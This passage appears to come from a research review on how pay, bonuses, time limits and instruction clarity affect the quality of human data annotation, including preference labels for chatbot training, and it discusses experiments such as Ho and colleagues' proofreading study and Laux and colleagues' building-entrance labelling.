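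An accuracy bonus ought to work better, since it pays for what the client wants. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) tested whether larger bonuses produce better work than smaller ones. Each annotator did two tasks of the same kind. In one experiment, annotators clicked alternating buttons as often as possible for three minutes, with a bonus for more than 400 correct clicks. In the other, they looked for five differences between two pictures, with a bonus for finding all five. Each task paid a base of 1 cent, and the bonus was 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents.

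The size of the bonus made no detectable difference. Annotators who could earn 32 cents on both tasks did about as well as those who could earn 4 cents on both, and spent about as long on the pictures.

Changing the bonus between the two tasks did affect how many differences annotators found. Some annotators could earn 32 cents for the first pair of pictures and 4 cents for the second, while others could earn 4 cents for both. Both groups could earn the same 4 cents on the second pair, but relative to their own first result, those whose bonus had fallen found 0.62 fewer differences out of five. Raising the bonus from 4 to 32 cents had a smaller effect, an improvement of 0.30 over people who stayed at 4 cents.

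Yin and colleagues excluded everyone who couldn't correctly say whether the second bonus was higher, lower or the same, which left 1,000 of 1,214 annotators in one experiment and 1,000 of 1,270 in the other. The results therefore describe only people who had noticed what happened to their pay, which probably makes the effect of a change look larger.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, got more encouraging results. They asked 1,000 annotators to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words containing 20 spelling mistakes they had inserted. Everyone accepted the job for 50 cents and learned about any bonus only afterwards. A third received no bonus, a third received an extra dollar regardless of their work, and a third could earn an extra dollar by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other annotators found.

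Under ordinary conditions, annotators offered the accuracy bonus found on average 1.3 more mistakes than those with no bonus. Annotators who received the extra dollar unconditionally also found 1.3 more. Because not everyone earned the bonus, the average payment was $0.97, compared with $1.50 for unconditional higher pay.

This is close to the experiment needed to test both the business case and the engineering view. Higher pay improved the work of people who were already there, so the higher rate couldn't have worked by attracting better people. The correct answers also didn't come from a client's debatable guideline.

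The improvement was modest, though. An extra dollar tripled the pay and helped workers find 1.3 more of the 20 mistakes. The tests were one-sided, with p-values of 0.042 for the bonus and 0.036 for the plain raise. If those had been the only results, it would be reasonable to suspect luck.

When Ho and colleagues repeated the proofreading task with different annotators, the same bonus led them to find an average of 1.2 more mistakes. In a different task, annotators judged whether the images in each of 20 pairs were identical. To stop the better-paid version from attracting different people, the researchers first recruited a pool of annotators for a few cents, then randomly assigned 800 of them to four pay schemes and showed each person only one version of the job. Annotators offered $1.50 did better than those offered 50 cents, but those offered 50 cents plus a $1 bonus for 80% accuracy did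 best.

Variations on the proofreading task showed that the details of a bonus matter:

- A bonus of 5 cents had little or no effect, while larger bonuses helped. Across the range tested, each extra dollar of bonus went with about 1.4 more mistakes found, with smaller gains at the top end.
- Setting the threshold at 25% of the mistakes found by others worked about as well as 75%. A threshold of 100% gave no significant improvement, perhaps because some people decided it was hopeless.
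- Annotators who had to find "5 typos" found 1.9 fewer than those who had to find 25% of what others found, although 25% of 20 mistakes is also 5. Annotators didn't know how many mistakes there were, so the percentage may have sounded like a higher standard.

### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what each experiment compared. Yin and colleagues had no group without a bonus, and even their smallest bonus, 4 cents, was four times the base payment. Ho and colleagues suggest that this may already have been enough to get all the effort people were prepared to give. They suggest that an earlier experiment by Shaw and colleagues had a negative result because its bonus, 3 cents on a base of 30, may have been too small for workers to care about. If these explanations are right, a bonus needs to be big enough to notice, but increasing it beyond some point has little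 further effect.

Anchoring, the tendency to judge a number by comparison with the first one seen, may explain why changes in pay mattered more than pay levels. Few people know what finding five differences between two pictures ought to pay, so they take the first offer as a guide. According to Yin and colleagues, Mason and Watts found signs of this when they asked annotators what a fair payment would have been. People named a sum somewhat above what they had received, so those on higher rates thought a higher sum was fair. One theory in labour economics holds that people work less hard when they feel underpaid. If that is right, a low rate that they regard as normal may do little harm, while a cut from a higher rate makes them work less hard.

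The effect of a raise is less clear. An experiment by Gilchrist and colleagues on oDesk, a platform for longer jobs, found that annotators worked better when a client hired them at $3 an hour and then raised their pay to $4 than when the client offered either rate from the start. Ho and colleagues didn't find this effect on Mechanical Turk, where a surprise dollar improved accuracy no more than a dollar announced in advance. Gratitude may take time to affect the work, and the Mechanical Turk jobs averaged about nine minutes, compared with three hours on oDesk.

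These experiments also don't show how long an anchor lasts. Someone who has labelled images at one rate for six months may react much more strongly to a cut than someone who has done one puzzle, or less strongly if they have got used to cuts. Clients who cut rates during a project should probably worry about the quality of the remaining labels, but experiments with a pair of puzzles can't establish how large any drop would be.

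Fear of rejection could explain why a plain raise improved proofreading. On Mechanical Turk a client can refuse to pay for poor work, so even a flat rate depends to some extent on quality. Annotators don't usually know how good is good enough. Ho and colleagues put this into a simple model, in which an annotator chooses the quality of work q that maximises

p × P(base | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q).

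Here p is the base payment, b is the bonus, and c(q) is the cost of the effort. The two probabilities are the annotator's guesses about the chance of receiving each payment for work of quality q. Suppose an annotator thinks a second reading of the article would raise the chance of approval from 80% to 95%. The second reading would add 7.5 cents to the expected payment at a rate of 50 cents, and 22.5 cents at a rate of $1.50. If the annotator values the time at 15 cents, the second reading is worthwhile only at the higher rate.

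The model also helps explain Mason and Watts's result. If a task is easy, or the instructions make clear what the client will accept, annotators have little uncertainty to reduce by working harder, so higher pay only makes them want to do more tasks.

To test this idea, Ho and colleagues told half the annotators in the first experiment that they would be paid as long as they found at least one mistake. This guarantee reduced the number of mistakes found by 1.5 among annotators with no bonus and by 1.3 among those who received an unconditional $1 bonus. It made no significant difference among those offered an accuracy bonus.

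This result does not fit the business case that security improves work. But the guarantee also came with a very low standard. Telling annotators that one mistake is enough implies that the job requires little proofreading, and the "5 typos" result suggests that a low stated target can reduce performance even when security stays the same. A fairer test would guarantee payment while asking annotators to find every mistake they could.

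Fear of rejection may not fully explain the effect of higher pay, because the raise seems to have helped even when payment was guaranteed. The reported differences imply that, among annotators with the guarantee, those who received the extra dollar found about 1.5 more mistakes than those who didn't. Ho and colleagues didn't include this among the six comparisons they tested, so it may be noise. It may also mean that some annotators didn't believe the guarantee, or that they worked harder for a client who paid decently, as Turkopticon says they do. The failure to find an effect of surprise doesn't rule out this last explanation, because people can appreciate a good rate they knew about in advance.

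The effect of a bonus also depends on the task. Ho and colleagues tried the accuracy bonus on two more jobs and found no significant overall effect on either. In one, 220 annotators copied out handwritten text. They were already about 95% accurate without a bonus, so they had little room to improve. In the other, 400 annotators transcribed short recordings of people with heavy accents. Accuracy without a bonus was only about 75%, but none of the three bonus thresholds tested raised it, probably because trying harder doesn't help much when annotators can't make out the words.

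Ho and colleagues call a task effort-responsive if people can do it better by trying harder. They used time as a rough measure of effort. Each additional minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found in proofreading and 0.17 more correct answers in comparing images. In the handwriting and audio tasks, people who took longer did no better. These are only correlations, and conscientious people may both take longer and make fewer mistakes. Still, clients can test a task cheaply by running a small pilot at a fixed rate and checking whether slower annotators are more accurate. If they aren't, an accuracy bonus is unlikely to help.

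It also suggests a limit to the business case. Higher pay could improve the labels of annotators who are able to do better but have no reason to. Where annotators lack the knowledge or ability the task requires, higher pay can't do much except attract different people. A client who raises the rate for medical labelling may well get better labels, but mainly because doctors apply, as the engineering view would expect.

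Later evidence largely fits this pattern. *Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments* lists several other studies in which pay improved work that researchers could check against a correct answer, and warns that many tasks have no such answer. Judging building entrances, for which Laux and colleagues offered an accuracy bonus, is a task that can be checked. Researchers have made less progress in how they set pay when it isn't the subject of the study. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 experiments in which crowdworkers made decisions with the help of AI. Forty-seven described both a base payment and a bonus, and 41 described only a base payment. Most gave no reason for the amount. If pay does influence how carefully people work, it may explain some of the differences between such experiments without anyone knowing.

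### Paying for preference comparisons

Preference comparisons are much harder to pay for by accuracy than proofreading, because two careful people can disagree about which answer is better.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, offer a model of the problem. They assume that an annotator treats some share η of the comparisons carefully and picks at random on the rest. If p is the share of careful people who would prefer answer A, this annotator chooses A with probability

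ηp + (1 − η)/2.

Suppose one annotator is always careful, and another is careful 80% of the time and otherwise picks at random. If 90% of careful people prefer A, the first annotator chooses A with probability 0.90 and the second with probability 0.82. If only 55% prefer A, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.54. On close comparisons, careless work therefore looks almost the same as careful work, so a client can't tell which to reward.

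Liu, Wang and colleagues examined four datasets in which most of the comparisons were close. They calculated how many of one person's labels a client would have to inspect to tell careful from careless annotators reasonably well. Three of the datasets required between 100 and 500 labels, even for an ideal inspector who knew how the whole population would vote. The fourth had clearer preferences and required far fewer. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert would have to redo a few hundred of them each week, so the client might as well hire the expert to do the labelling.

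Their cheaper alternative is to show annotators some comparisons twice and pay them according to how often they give the same answer. A perfectly careful annotator with stable preferences would always give the same answer. Someone who is careful 80% of the time would do so on 90% of the repeats, because a random answer matches the earlier one half the time. The client doesn't need an expert, and annotators don't lose pay for having unusual tastes.

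The multitasking argument also applies to this check. A consistency bonus rewards annotators for being consistent, which they can do more easily by using a shortcut than by reading carefully. For example, an annotator who always chooses the longer answer will pass every time. The model leaves this out because it assumes that careless annotators choose at random, which makes their errors random. If many annotators use the same shortcut, they will share the same errors, and a consistency bonus could encourage this.

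Liu, Wang and colleagues also compared two ways of basing pay on a quality check. One pays a bonus for passing a threshold, such as 90% consistent answers, and the other pays in proportion to the score. They measured how far each falls short of an ideal arrangement in which the client can see exactly how careful the annotator is. The shortfall shrinks as 1/n under proportional pay, where n is the number of labels checked, and more slowly, as 1/√(n log n), under a threshold bonus. Checking four times as many labels therefore cuts the shortfall to a quarter with proportional pay, but only to a little under half with a threshold bonus.

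A threshold bonus does worse partly because annotators earn nothing for extra care once they are fairly sure of passing, so they aim somewhat above the threshold and stay there. Any check also covers only a sample of labels, so careful annotators sometimes fail by bad luck, and those who dislike risk want compensation for that possibility. If annotators were indifferent to risk, proportional pay would match the ideal however few labels the client checked. Annotators who rely on this week's earnings for food or medicine are presumably far from indifferent, so the same bonus scheme may be a worse deal for them than for someone labelling in their spare time.

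These results come from a mathematical model of an annotator, but a related experiment used paid annotators. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) recruited 90 people on Prolific, a platform for online studies, to choose the safer of two chatbot answers. Each person judged nine pairs, including two gold questions, and could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both gold questions right. The gold questions looked like any other pair for 45 of the annotators, while for the other 45 the prompt said that they were attention checks and which answer to select.

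Annotators who got both disguised gold questions right were 92.2% accurate on the other seven pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who missed at least one. For the open attention checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Disguised questions seem somewhat better at identifying careful annotators, although with groups this small, the difference could well be due to chance.

Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether offering it made anyone more careful. The 11-point gap may exist only because careful people do well on all the questions. Testing the bonus's effect would require another group with the same gold questions and no bonus, much like the one in Ho and colleagues' proofreading study.

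Another weakness of gold questions for preferences is that they give annotators little reason to work hard on difficult pairs. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using pairs with very certain answers, since otherwise the client would punish honest disagreement. They also chose fairly clear pairs for the rest of their experiment so that they could score them. In real preference data, a bonus tied to clear pairs gives annotators a reason to read closely enough to spot an obviously dangerous answer, but much less reason to spend five minutes checking which of two plausible medical answers has the right dose. Extra effort might improve the label most on these harder comparisons.

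Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument suggests paying a fixed hourly wage when a client can't measure the part of the work it cares about. This would at least stop rewarding annotators for skipping checks. But an hourly annotator who can lose the job for missing a target time has much the same reason to hurry as one on a piece rate.

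## Time pressure and labelling speed

Annotators may hurry because they are paid per item or because a timer forces them to, and in both cases they give up some accuracy for speed. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) describes this exchange as one of the most widespread effects in the study of behaviour, found in insects and rodents as well as people. But a deadline often prevents annotators from slowing down for a difficult item, as they could if they chose their own pace.

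### How a deadline causes errors

Psychologists usually explain the tradeoff between speed and accuracy with a threshold. According to *Brain and Behavior in Decision-Making*, people gather evidence for each possible answer and choose the first answer whose evidence reaches a certain amount. Lowering this threshold makes decisions faster but more often wrong. For example, an annotator with a low threshold might see an insult and flag the post as harassment before reaching a reply that shows two friends are joking.

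According to Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014), in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines*, people who want to earn as much as possible should decide on less and less evidence as a deadline approaches, and should start doing so earlier if they are unsure how much time is left.

*Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans* reports an experiment in which 21 people judged which way a cloud of dots was mostly moving. With no time limit, they were right 86.8% of the time and typically took 1.19 seconds. With a deadline of 1.4 seconds, accuracy fell to 77.8% and the typical answer took 0.70 seconds, half the time allowed. The penalty for missing the deadline was ten times the penalty for a wrong answer, so people answered well before it. Annotators who could lose their account for missing a target may well also work faster than they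 need to.

The loss should depend on how quickly an item gives up its evidence. Suppose an annotator is choosing between two labels, and accuracy rises with time t according to

accuracy = 50% + 45% × (1 − e^(−t/T)).

Here T is 3 seconds for an easy item and 20 seconds for a hard one. These values are invented, but the curve has a typical shape. Accuracy starts at 50%, the rate for random guessing, then rises quickly and levels off.

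| Time per item | Easy item | Hard item |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 86.5% | 60.0% |
| 10 seconds | 93.4% | 67.7% |
| 30 seconds | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| 60 seconds | 95.0% | 92.8% |

Cutting the time per item from 30 seconds to 10 lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points on easy items and by 17 on hard ones. If 80% of the items are easy, average accuracy falls only from 93% to 88%, even though nearly a third of the labels on hard items are now wrong. A client whose gold questions are all easy would see a drop of less than two points.

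Some items, such as the heavily accented recordings in Ho and colleagues' transcription task, are so hard that extra time doesn't help. A deadline should do little harm to the labelling of these items. It does the most harm when annotators can label an item correctly, but only slowly.

### Experiments with time limits

Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024) proposed time limits in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* to make flat-rate pay fairer, because annotators would not spend much longer on a task than the rate assumed. They randomly assigned 30 annotators to see photographs of dogs for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds. Each annotator then chose among ten breeds, with no time limit. When two very similar terriers were counted as one breed, accuracy was 88.3% at 0.1 seconds, 97.8% at 1 second and 96.0% at 2.5 seconds. With ten people in each group, the small drop at 2.5 seconds could be due to chance, or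 to boredom, since nobody could answer early.

Accuracy fell more on hard images, as the curve predicts. When the dog was small in the picture, accuracy fell from 95.0% at one second to 68.8% at a tenth of a second.

Lim and colleagues reduced the errors by combining the answers of three annotators and keeping only photographs on which at least two chose the same breed. Even in the fastest group, over 99% of these labels were correct, but only 161 of the 250 photographs qualified, compared with 212 in the one-second group. The client would have to pay for more labels on the rest, which are probably the difficult ones.

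Reading a document takes longer than recognising a dog in an image. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) asked annotators to judge how relevant documents were to a search topic, and concluded that limiting their time improved the labels. The details in Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, suggest a different explanation for the improvement.

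With no time limit, the median annotator took about 13 seconds per document. Pooled labels matched those of a group of trained students with a kappa of 0.50 for American annotators and 0.47 for Indian ones. Setting a maximum of 15 or 30 seconds on the same documents made almost no difference, with kappa between 0.47 and 0.50. The clear improvement, to 0.61 for Americans at 30 seconds, came in an experiment that kept each document on screen for a fixed time and didn't let annotators move on sooner. Thirty seconds is more than twice the median time without a limit, so most annotators had to slow down.

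That experiment also compared ways of spending the same 150 seconds of labour on each document, from 25 labels at 6 seconds each to 3 labels at 50 seconds each. The best results came from five or six labels at 25 to 30 seconds. Among American annotators, five labels at 30 seconds gave a kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for 25 labels at 6 seconds. Among Indian annotators, the figures were 0.50 and 0.38. The results vary erratically between neighbouring time limits, so the exact optimum is unreliable, but they are evidence against the engineering view that a client can always make up for hurried work by buying more of it.

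Shorter limits reduced quality somewhat. The Americans' kappa was 0.52 when documents disappeared after 15 seconds and 0.39 when they disappeared after three. Seven seconds was enough for the Americans (0.51) but apparently not for the Indian annotators, whose kappa fell from 0.43 to 0.36. Everyone worked through the limits from longest to shortest, so practice may have hidden part of the loss. *Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019) tested 60 people on a similar task with limits of 15, 30 and 60 seconds. It found no significant loss of quality even at 15 seconds, which is what we should expect if most people need only 13.

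### Quotas at the patent office

These experiments lasted minutes, and nobody's job depended on them. Patent examiners' work resembles annotation in some ways, since they judge documents against written rules and have a time allowance for each one. Frakes and Wasserman studied 1.4 million applications to the US patent office in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2014). Each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts an examiner's allowance by roughly 10 to 15%. For patent applications in artificial intelligence, for example, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours each at one of the junior grades to 23.4 hours at a senior one.

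Frakes and Wasserman followed the same patent examiners through their promotions and adjusted for years of experience. As their time allowance fell by about half, the share of applications the examiners granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. They also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to justify. Some promotions also reduced supervision, but others cut the time allowance without reducing it.

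A higher grant rate doesn't prove that examiners made more mistakes. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. As support, they report that patents granted after these promotions were generally less likely to be renewed or cited.

An examiner who can't give a reason for rejecting an application has to grant it, so a shortage of time pushes all examiners towards approval. Annotators who check labels suggested by an AI model are in a similar position if approving a label takes one click and objecting takes an explanation. Rushed annotators would then tend to make the same mistake of approving wrong labels.

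### Making very fast labels accurate

Datasets labelled under time pressure can still be usable. In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (Krishna, Hata and colleagues, 2016), annotators viewed ten images a second and had to press a key whenever they saw a particular object, such as a dog. Nobody can react that fast, so the key presses always came late, and annotators missed some dogs altogether.

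The method corrects for the delay in three steps.

1. A calibration test measures how late people are. Annotators reacted on average 378 milliseconds after the target appeared, with a standard deviation of 92. At ten images a second, the key press usually comes during the third image after the dog, give or take one.
2. Software spreads the probability of being a dog over the images that appeared around 378 milliseconds before each key press. One press can't separate the dog from its neighbours in the stream.
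3. Each annotator sees the images in a different random order. The dog may follow a chair in one stream and a bus in another. When the software combines the probabilities, the dog scores highly from everyone who noticed it, while the chair and the bus gain only from the streams in which they happened to be nearby.

The software then labels every image above some cut-off as a dog. A higher cut-off produces fewer false labels but misses more dogs.

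Krishna and colleagues had annotators identify images of dogs, people riding motorcycles, and people eating breakfast. Five annotators who each spent a tenth of a second per image had a precision of 0.97, the same as three annotators who worked at their own pace and each took 1.7 seconds. The fast method needed about a tenth of the annotator time. Its recall was lower, at 0.81 compared with 0.96, and was lowest for eating breakfast (0.74). Using ten annotators raised recall to 0.96 and took a fifth of the annotator time of the self-paced method. The fast method also worked for short articles, at two seconds each, when annotators only had to recognise the topic.

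The method failed when annotators instead had to press the key for images without a dog. Recall fell to 0.31, and the stream had to slow to half a second per image to bring it up to 0.90. People can spot a dog at a glance, but they have to search the whole picture to confirm that there isn't one. In the main task, the images that annotators missed were mostly unusual examples of their kind. Random ordering corrects for delayed key presses, but it does little when every annotator overlooks the same unusual dog, so the resulting training data would contain too few of these examples.

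Krishna and colleagues told annotators to expect mistakes, promised to accept their work if they caught a few known images, and collected several answers for each item. The annotators didn't report a significantly heavier workload than people working at their own pace. These conditions were quite unlike those of an ordinary speed target. A vendor that only halves the time per item gets the errors without the repeated answers needed to correct them.

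### Why time spent is a poor guide

Vendors log how long annotators take, so it is tempting to look for the effect of time pressure in those logs. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, show how misleading this can be. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in ten company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors in some of them. They randomly varied three things:

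- whether annotators who rejected a figure had to type in the correct one
- whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10% of annotators would earn a bonus of £0.75.

The first three suggestions and the bonus had no clear effect. Annotators who had to type in a correction rejected fewer incorrect figures but also fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed (68% with the requirement and 66% without).

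Beck and colleagues set no time limit for their annotators and found almost no simple correlation between total time and accuracy (below 0.04). Annotators spent an average of 55 seconds both on the tables they got right and on those they got wrong. But when the researchers divided annotators into quartiles by total time and adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and the experimental conditions, those who took longer were more accurate. The slower annotators overlooked fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct figures.

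A few people who leave the page open while they take a break can distort a simple correlation, but they affect a comparison of quartiles much less. Adjusting for other differences between people may matter too. Neither result shows what would have happened if the researchers had given everyone 30 seconds.

Other studies in which annotators chose their own speed are just as hard to interpret. In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), annotators who took longer to label videos had slightly higher recall (a correlation of 0.227) but practically the same precision. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) found that both unusually fast and unusually slow annotators tended to be less accurate. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled tweets in Setswana, and the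 typical gap between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9. Agreement also fell, but the biggest drop came after the students had stopped getting faster.

Differences in task difficulty and annotator skill can both hide the benefit of extra time. Lim and colleagues looked at an earlier image-labelling study without time limits and found that 2,425 annotators spent longer, on average, on the images they got wrong, while 118 spent longer on those they got right. Hard images take longer and are easier to get wrong, so this result doesn't show that looking longer caused the mistakes.

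Differences in skill can also hide the effect of time pressure. Suppose an experienced annotator gets 95% right in 10 seconds per item, and a beginner gets 85% right in 30 seconds. In their logs, faster work goes with higher accuracy. But if the vendor set a 10-second limit for both, the expert's accuracy would stay the same and the beginner's might drop to 70%. Time spent depends on the item and the annotator as well as the pressure, so the effect of pressure can only be measured by changing the time allowed.

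### Speed targets at large technology companies

Most evidence about speed targets in the industry comes from workers' own accounts. Annotators complained about short target times in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, but these complaints are opinions and don't measure how accurately they worked. In Data Workers' Inquiry's *This is Capitalism* (2026), Luciana, who annotates language data for Apple through an outsourcing firm in Spain, describes intense pressure to meet "impossible productivity targets". Her account draws on her own experience and interviews with colleagues. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) finds that high output demands are well documented in content moderation and safety labelling, but that there is little direct evidence about people who rank chatbot answers.

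A time target probably does more harm if it applies to every item than if it applies only to the average. In the earlier mix of 80% easy items and 20% hard ones, with a target of 20 seconds, an annotator who must spend exactly 20 seconds on each item would get about 78% of the hard ones right. An annotator who can spend 10 seconds on easy items and 60 on hard ones would meet the same average and get 93% of the hard ones right. This only works if the annotator can tell which items are hard and the vendor doesn't treat one slow item as idling.

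Clients also can't use agreement between annotators to tell whether a target is too tight. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement measures, notes that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments and may raise agreement for the wrong reasons.

Imposed deadlines clearly reduce accuracy when they leave people less time than they need, but the evidence doesn't show how many commercial targets are that tight. The Brazilian fact-checkers Dias described had 90 seconds per post, longer than any limit in the labelling experiments above. That is more than enough time to recognise a dog, but it may be too little to find a reliable source for a political claim. A vendor could test whether its own targets are too tight by randomly giving some annotators twice as long and having experts check the hardest items from both groups with no time limit.

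## Instructions, questions and feedback

An annotator with plenty of time can still give the wrong label if the guideline doesn't explain what the client wants. Suppose a guideline for flagging harassment doesn't cover sarcasm. Some annotators will flag a sarcastic threat and others will let it pass, so their labels for such comments will vary more or less at random. If the guideline instead includes a sarcastic threat as an example, but its author has mistakenly marked it as harmless, almost every annotator will let sarcastic threats pass.

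If the instructions don't mention sarcasm, annotators will label it differently, and the client can see the disagreement and investigate. The bad example leads annotators to make the same mistake, and their agreement makes the labels look reliable. Leaving sarcasm out of the instructions can also cause a shared mistake if most annotators happen to guess the same way.

### Five sources of bad labels

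Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of annotation problems, which need different remedies. The examples below are invented but use the building entrances from Laux and colleagues' experiment.

| Source | Example | Remedies Harvey and colleagues suggest | What better conditions could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: the annotator doesn't follow the instructions | A tired annotator overlooks a step | Retrain annotators, give them feedback or remove them | Allow more time and rest, or reward care |
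| Ambiguity: the instructions don't settle the answer | The guideline doesn't mention ramps without handrails | Improve the instructions or the set of labels | Give annotators clearer rules and someone to ask |
| Impossibility: the item lacks the necessary information | A parked van hides the doorstep | Prepare the data again or drop the item | Little, beyond paying for a "can't tell" answer |
| Subjectivity: the answer depends on values or opinions | Annotators differ on whether a ramp is "easy to use" | Improve the instructions or the set of labels | Little, since the client has to decide whose opinion counts |
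| Identity: the wrong kind of annotator gave the label | The client wants wheelchair users' opinions and gets a chatbot's | Remove unsuitable annotators | Attract the right people with better pay |

The researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed mostly attributed errors to honest mistakes, such as those caused by tiredness or by judging a text's tone from a few keywords. Better conditions could plausibly reduce these mistakes, but they can't help annotators label what they can't see, such as a doorstep hidden behind a van.

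All five problems can appear in the statistics as a label that differs from the expected answer. Harvey and colleagues suggest letting annotators mark an item as impossible to label, which separates gaps in the data from gaps in the guideline. They also suggest showing people the same item twice to help separate ambiguity from subjectivity, presumably because people repeat their opinions more consistently than their guesses. But if a client pays only for completed labels, an annotator who can't tell has a reason to guess.

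### A test of clear rules

Laux and colleagues recruited 307 people on Prolific and had each of them label the same 100 photographs in random order. Half the photographs showed barrier-free entrances. Each annotator saw one of three sets of instructions, which stayed on screen throughout:

- The vague standard required entrances to be "accessible for wheelchair users without help by another person".
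- The clear rules said that entrances "must be step-less", allowed a doorstep or kerb of up to 2 cm, and added that ramps "must feature a handrail".
- The incomplete rules also ruled out steps and required ramps to be safe and easy to use, but gave no maximum height for a doorstep and didn't mention handrails.

About half the annotators, chosen at random, could also earn a £3 bonus. The researchers checked ten of each person's labels and paid the bonus if at least eight were right.

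Accuracy was 85.6% with the clear rules. With the incomplete rules it was 76.8%, hardly better than the 74.9% with the vague one-sentence standard. The bonus made much less difference than clear rules did, with accuracy of 80.1% among those who could earn it and 78.2% among those who couldn't.

The bonus had a statistically significant effect only among annotators with the clear rules. Spending longer on the photographs was also most strongly associated with higher accuracy in this group. Both results make sense, because extra care is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to look for. Annotators who could earn the bonus spent 27% longer on each photograph, so a client who offers one for a vague task may mostly be paying people to spend longer trying to work out what the task requires.

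The working paper is inconsistent on some details. It gives the accuracy of the best group, with both clear rules and the bonus, as 87.5% in one place and 86.7% in another. A table caption puts the effect of clear rules at 24 percentage points, but the table itself gives 13. The 13 is probably a percentage increase rather than percentage points, since the table's baseline of 4.27 looks like the natural logarithm of about 72.

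The confusion over pay matters more. Annotators in the bonus groups read that the base rate was £4.50 an hour, but the description of the procedure says everyone received £4.50 for the whole study, which took an average of 4.68 minutes. At the hourly rate, base pay would be 35p. The £3 bonus would then be more than eight times the base pay, not two-thirds of it as the paper calculates. Either way, £3 was a lot for a few minutes' work, but it had a small effect.

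A bigger problem is that one of the researchers created the answer key by labelling the photographs according to the clear rules, so only annotators given those rules could see the criteria behind it. An annotator who called a gentle ramp without a handrail barrier-free would be marked wrong, even if a wheelchair user could get in easily.

The mistakes are consistent with this. On barrier-free entrances, accuracy ranged from 86% to 95%. On the other entrances, it averaged 60% with the vague standard and 76% with the clear rules. Annotators given the vague standard did no better there than those given the incomplete rules. Neither of these two groups knew about the handrail rule, which Laux and colleagues call crucial for identifying barriers.

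They reply that annotators with the clear rules still made mistakes, that a variety of opinions about accessibility isn't desirable, and that they took the rules from German building codes. The last reply is the strongest, because building codes give the rules some authority beyond the researchers' own judgment. The experiment shows that people apply a client's definition much better when the client explains it. To show that the rules also made the labels more accurate, it would need an independent answer key, such as the judgments of wheelchair users who had visited the entrances.

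If the answer key is right, the mistakes could also be harmful, because a model trained on labels from the vague standard would learn to overlook barriers. Practice probably wouldn't correct these mistakes. Annotators became more accurate over time, but mainly on the barrier-free entrances. They received no feedback on individual photographs, and people are unlikely to discover a handrail rule that nobody has mentioned.

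Clients can also make a guideline easier to follow by leaving out something that matters. One researcher told Harvey and colleagues about labelling gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. Speakers interrupted one another so often that the team struggled to decide whether to count one exchange once or three times. The team chose to label longer passages, expecting this to improve agreement. A remark that came up several times in a passage then counted only once, although the researcher thought the repetition made it more powerful.

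### Pictures and examples

Adding detail doesn't always help. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, had 864 annotators outline medical instruments in 14,040 surgical images. Some annotators got a short text, some got a longer text with counterexamples and unusual cases, and some got the longer text with pictures. The correct outlines came from an existing dataset. The researchers measured how well each outline matched the correct one with the Dice coefficient:

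Dice = 2 × shared area / (area of the annotator's outline + area of the correct outline)

A perfect match scores 1. The score is 0 if the outlines don't overlap at all, for example because the annotator missed the instrument. Rädsch and colleagues count a score of 0 as a severe error.

The longer text made no significant difference, with severe errors rising by a median of 0.4% across the five providers of annotators. Adding pictures to the longer text cut severe errors by a median of 33.9%, and by at least 13.6% at every provider. The pictures seem to have helped annotators recognise instruments, mostly in difficult images with poor lighting or overlapping objects. Once annotators had found an instrument, they didn't outline it significantly better.

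Laux and colleagues cite this study as support for putting more information into instructions, but only its findings on pictures support that. The clear rules in their own study contained a criterion that annotators could hardly have guessed. The longer text about surgical instruments probably contained little that annotators could use without seeing an example.

Rädsch and colleagues also surveyed 298 professional annotators, who named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work, ahead of lapses in concentration (50%) and poor input data (45%). The annotators expected thorough descriptions and pictures to improve their labels. The pictures helped but, at least for this task, the descriptions did not, so a client should test a new guideline as well as asking annotators what they would like.

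Better instructions also didn't eliminate the differences between workforces. Annotators at four professional companies made far fewer severe errors than people on Mechanical Turk, whichever instructions they had. Pictures in the instructions reduced severe errors by a median of 34.4% at the companies and by only 13.6% on Mechanical Turk. Pay, experience and selection could all explain the gap, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

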